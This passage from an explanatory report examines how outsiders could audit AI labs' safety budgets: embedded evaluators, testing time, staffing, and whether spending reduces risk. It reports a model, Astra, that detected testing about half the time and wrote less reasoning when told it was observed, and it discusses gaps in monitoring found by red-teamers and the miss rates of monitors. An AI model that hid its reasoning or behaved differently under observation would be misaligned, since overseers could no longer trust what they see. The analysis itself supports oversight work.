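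Although METR wasn't checking the safety budget, staff numbers, training compute and spending on agents are close to what an auditor would need to check it, so Anthropic can evidently collect such data and share it in confidence. McCandlish's reasons for redaction would also be weaker for a safety budget. Knowing that safety got 6% of R&D compute in one week of July doesn't help a competitor train a better model. A competitor that knew both the share and the number of compute hours could perhaps calculate the company's total compute, but an auditor could publish only the share and confirm privately that the hours arrived.

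### What embedded evaluators are meant to add

METR's 11-week review was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. Outside testers usually examine a model shortly before its release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and investigate the decisions behind a problem. They could also see whether a planned safety test took place and, if it ended early, ask the engineers why.

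Whether they do so depends on their instructions. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. thezvi lists the four claims it will assess, all about whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. None covers whether OpenAI's safety teams have enough resources. A safety lead who wants outside help with a budget should try to add that question before the evaluator signs its contract.

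Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters for budgets because the only evidence of a refused request may be someone's memory of a meeting. A written record of requests and answers would give an evaluator something to check.

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text.

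Another problem is that evaluators can have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business. METR is more independent because it takes donations instead of fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

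There are also very few evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on METR's embedded team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thought the team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Six people could still check a budget, which takes far less reading than auditing a whole company's safety practices.

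Outside evaluators would need employees to speak freely, and that may be difficult at OpenAI. The company said it fired three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, so evaluators should have a protected way to hear from staff, whoever is right about the firings.

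### Early signs of failure

A safety budget usually starts to fail before anyone announces a cut. A team can watch for these signs:

- Refused requests. Keep a list of every request, with its size, date, answer and the reason given. A refusal means little if every team is short of chips. It means more if capability teams get most of what they ask for and the safety team keeps hearing no, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.
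- Older chips. Look up the chip type and memory for each job, and convert the hours into a common unit.
- Shortened testing. Record when testers first get the version that the company plans to release, and count the working days until the release. Time spent on an earlier version shouldn't count in full.
- Unfilled posts. Count the people who have started work, not the posts that management has approved. Outsiders can look at job advertisements, but a company can leave an advertisement up for months without hiring anyone.
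- Changed definitions. Recalculate last quarter's figures under the new rule. Outsiders can compare old and new versions of a company's published policy.
- Staff lent back to product work. Ask managers each month how many days people spent on safety, because a team can lose several full-time posts to a product launch without anyone leaving. Outsiders could ask Anthropic the same question about the more than 100 employees it moved to safety and security in November.

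Testing time has the clearest public record. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released that month, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. METR also said it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time.

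OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That can justify a shorter testing period if the company can show that testers ran the same checks in fewer days. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Extra chips can't replace that time if people need weeks to think of the right questions. A team could receive all 4,000 GPU-hours it requested for testing a model and still have to approve the release before it understood the results.

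Tests can also come too late to affect a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. The records should therefore include the dates when employees and customers each got the model.

A policy change can reduce a safety team's budget even if no one refuses a funding request. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026). If OpenAI used that exception, a team whose budget depended on those requirements could lose its claim to the money.

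### Whether the spending reduces risk

Even a budget that arrives in full may not make the company's models safer. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who ran OpenAI's extra tests of Astra found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Spending twice as much on the same tests probably wouldn't have settled whether it was safe, because good behaviour is weak evidence of safety when a model may know it is being watched.

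Monitoring can be expensive and still miss things. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get around OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic in March. The companies could fix what the testers found, whereas a budget report would have shown only that both monitoring systems were running.

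Activity figures have the same weakness. According to Business Today, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August, or over 21,000 decisions. The low rate might mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot, and more spending wouldn't show which is true.

A company can estimate how much its monitor misses by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches. Suppose the monitor catches 160 of 200, or 80%. The company then increases its monitoring budget by 50%, and the monitor catches 170 of 200, or 85%. With only 200 planted actions, the improvement could easily be luck. Even if it's real, more harmful actions may be getting through than before. If agents attempted 1,000 harmful actions in the first quarter, the monitor would have missed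 about 200. If the company then doubled its use of agents and they attempted 2,000, the monitor would miss about 300.

Faster progress has a similar effect on testing. If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimates, the same number of testing hours each quarter has to cover about twice as much new capability. A budget report should therefore give a result next to each amount spent: the share of planted actions the monitor caught, the questions testers still couldn't answer at release, and the alignment methods the company used in its next model. For security, it could give how long hired attackers took to reach the model weights. People outside the funded team should choose the planted actions and hire the attackers, since the team's next budget may depend on the results.
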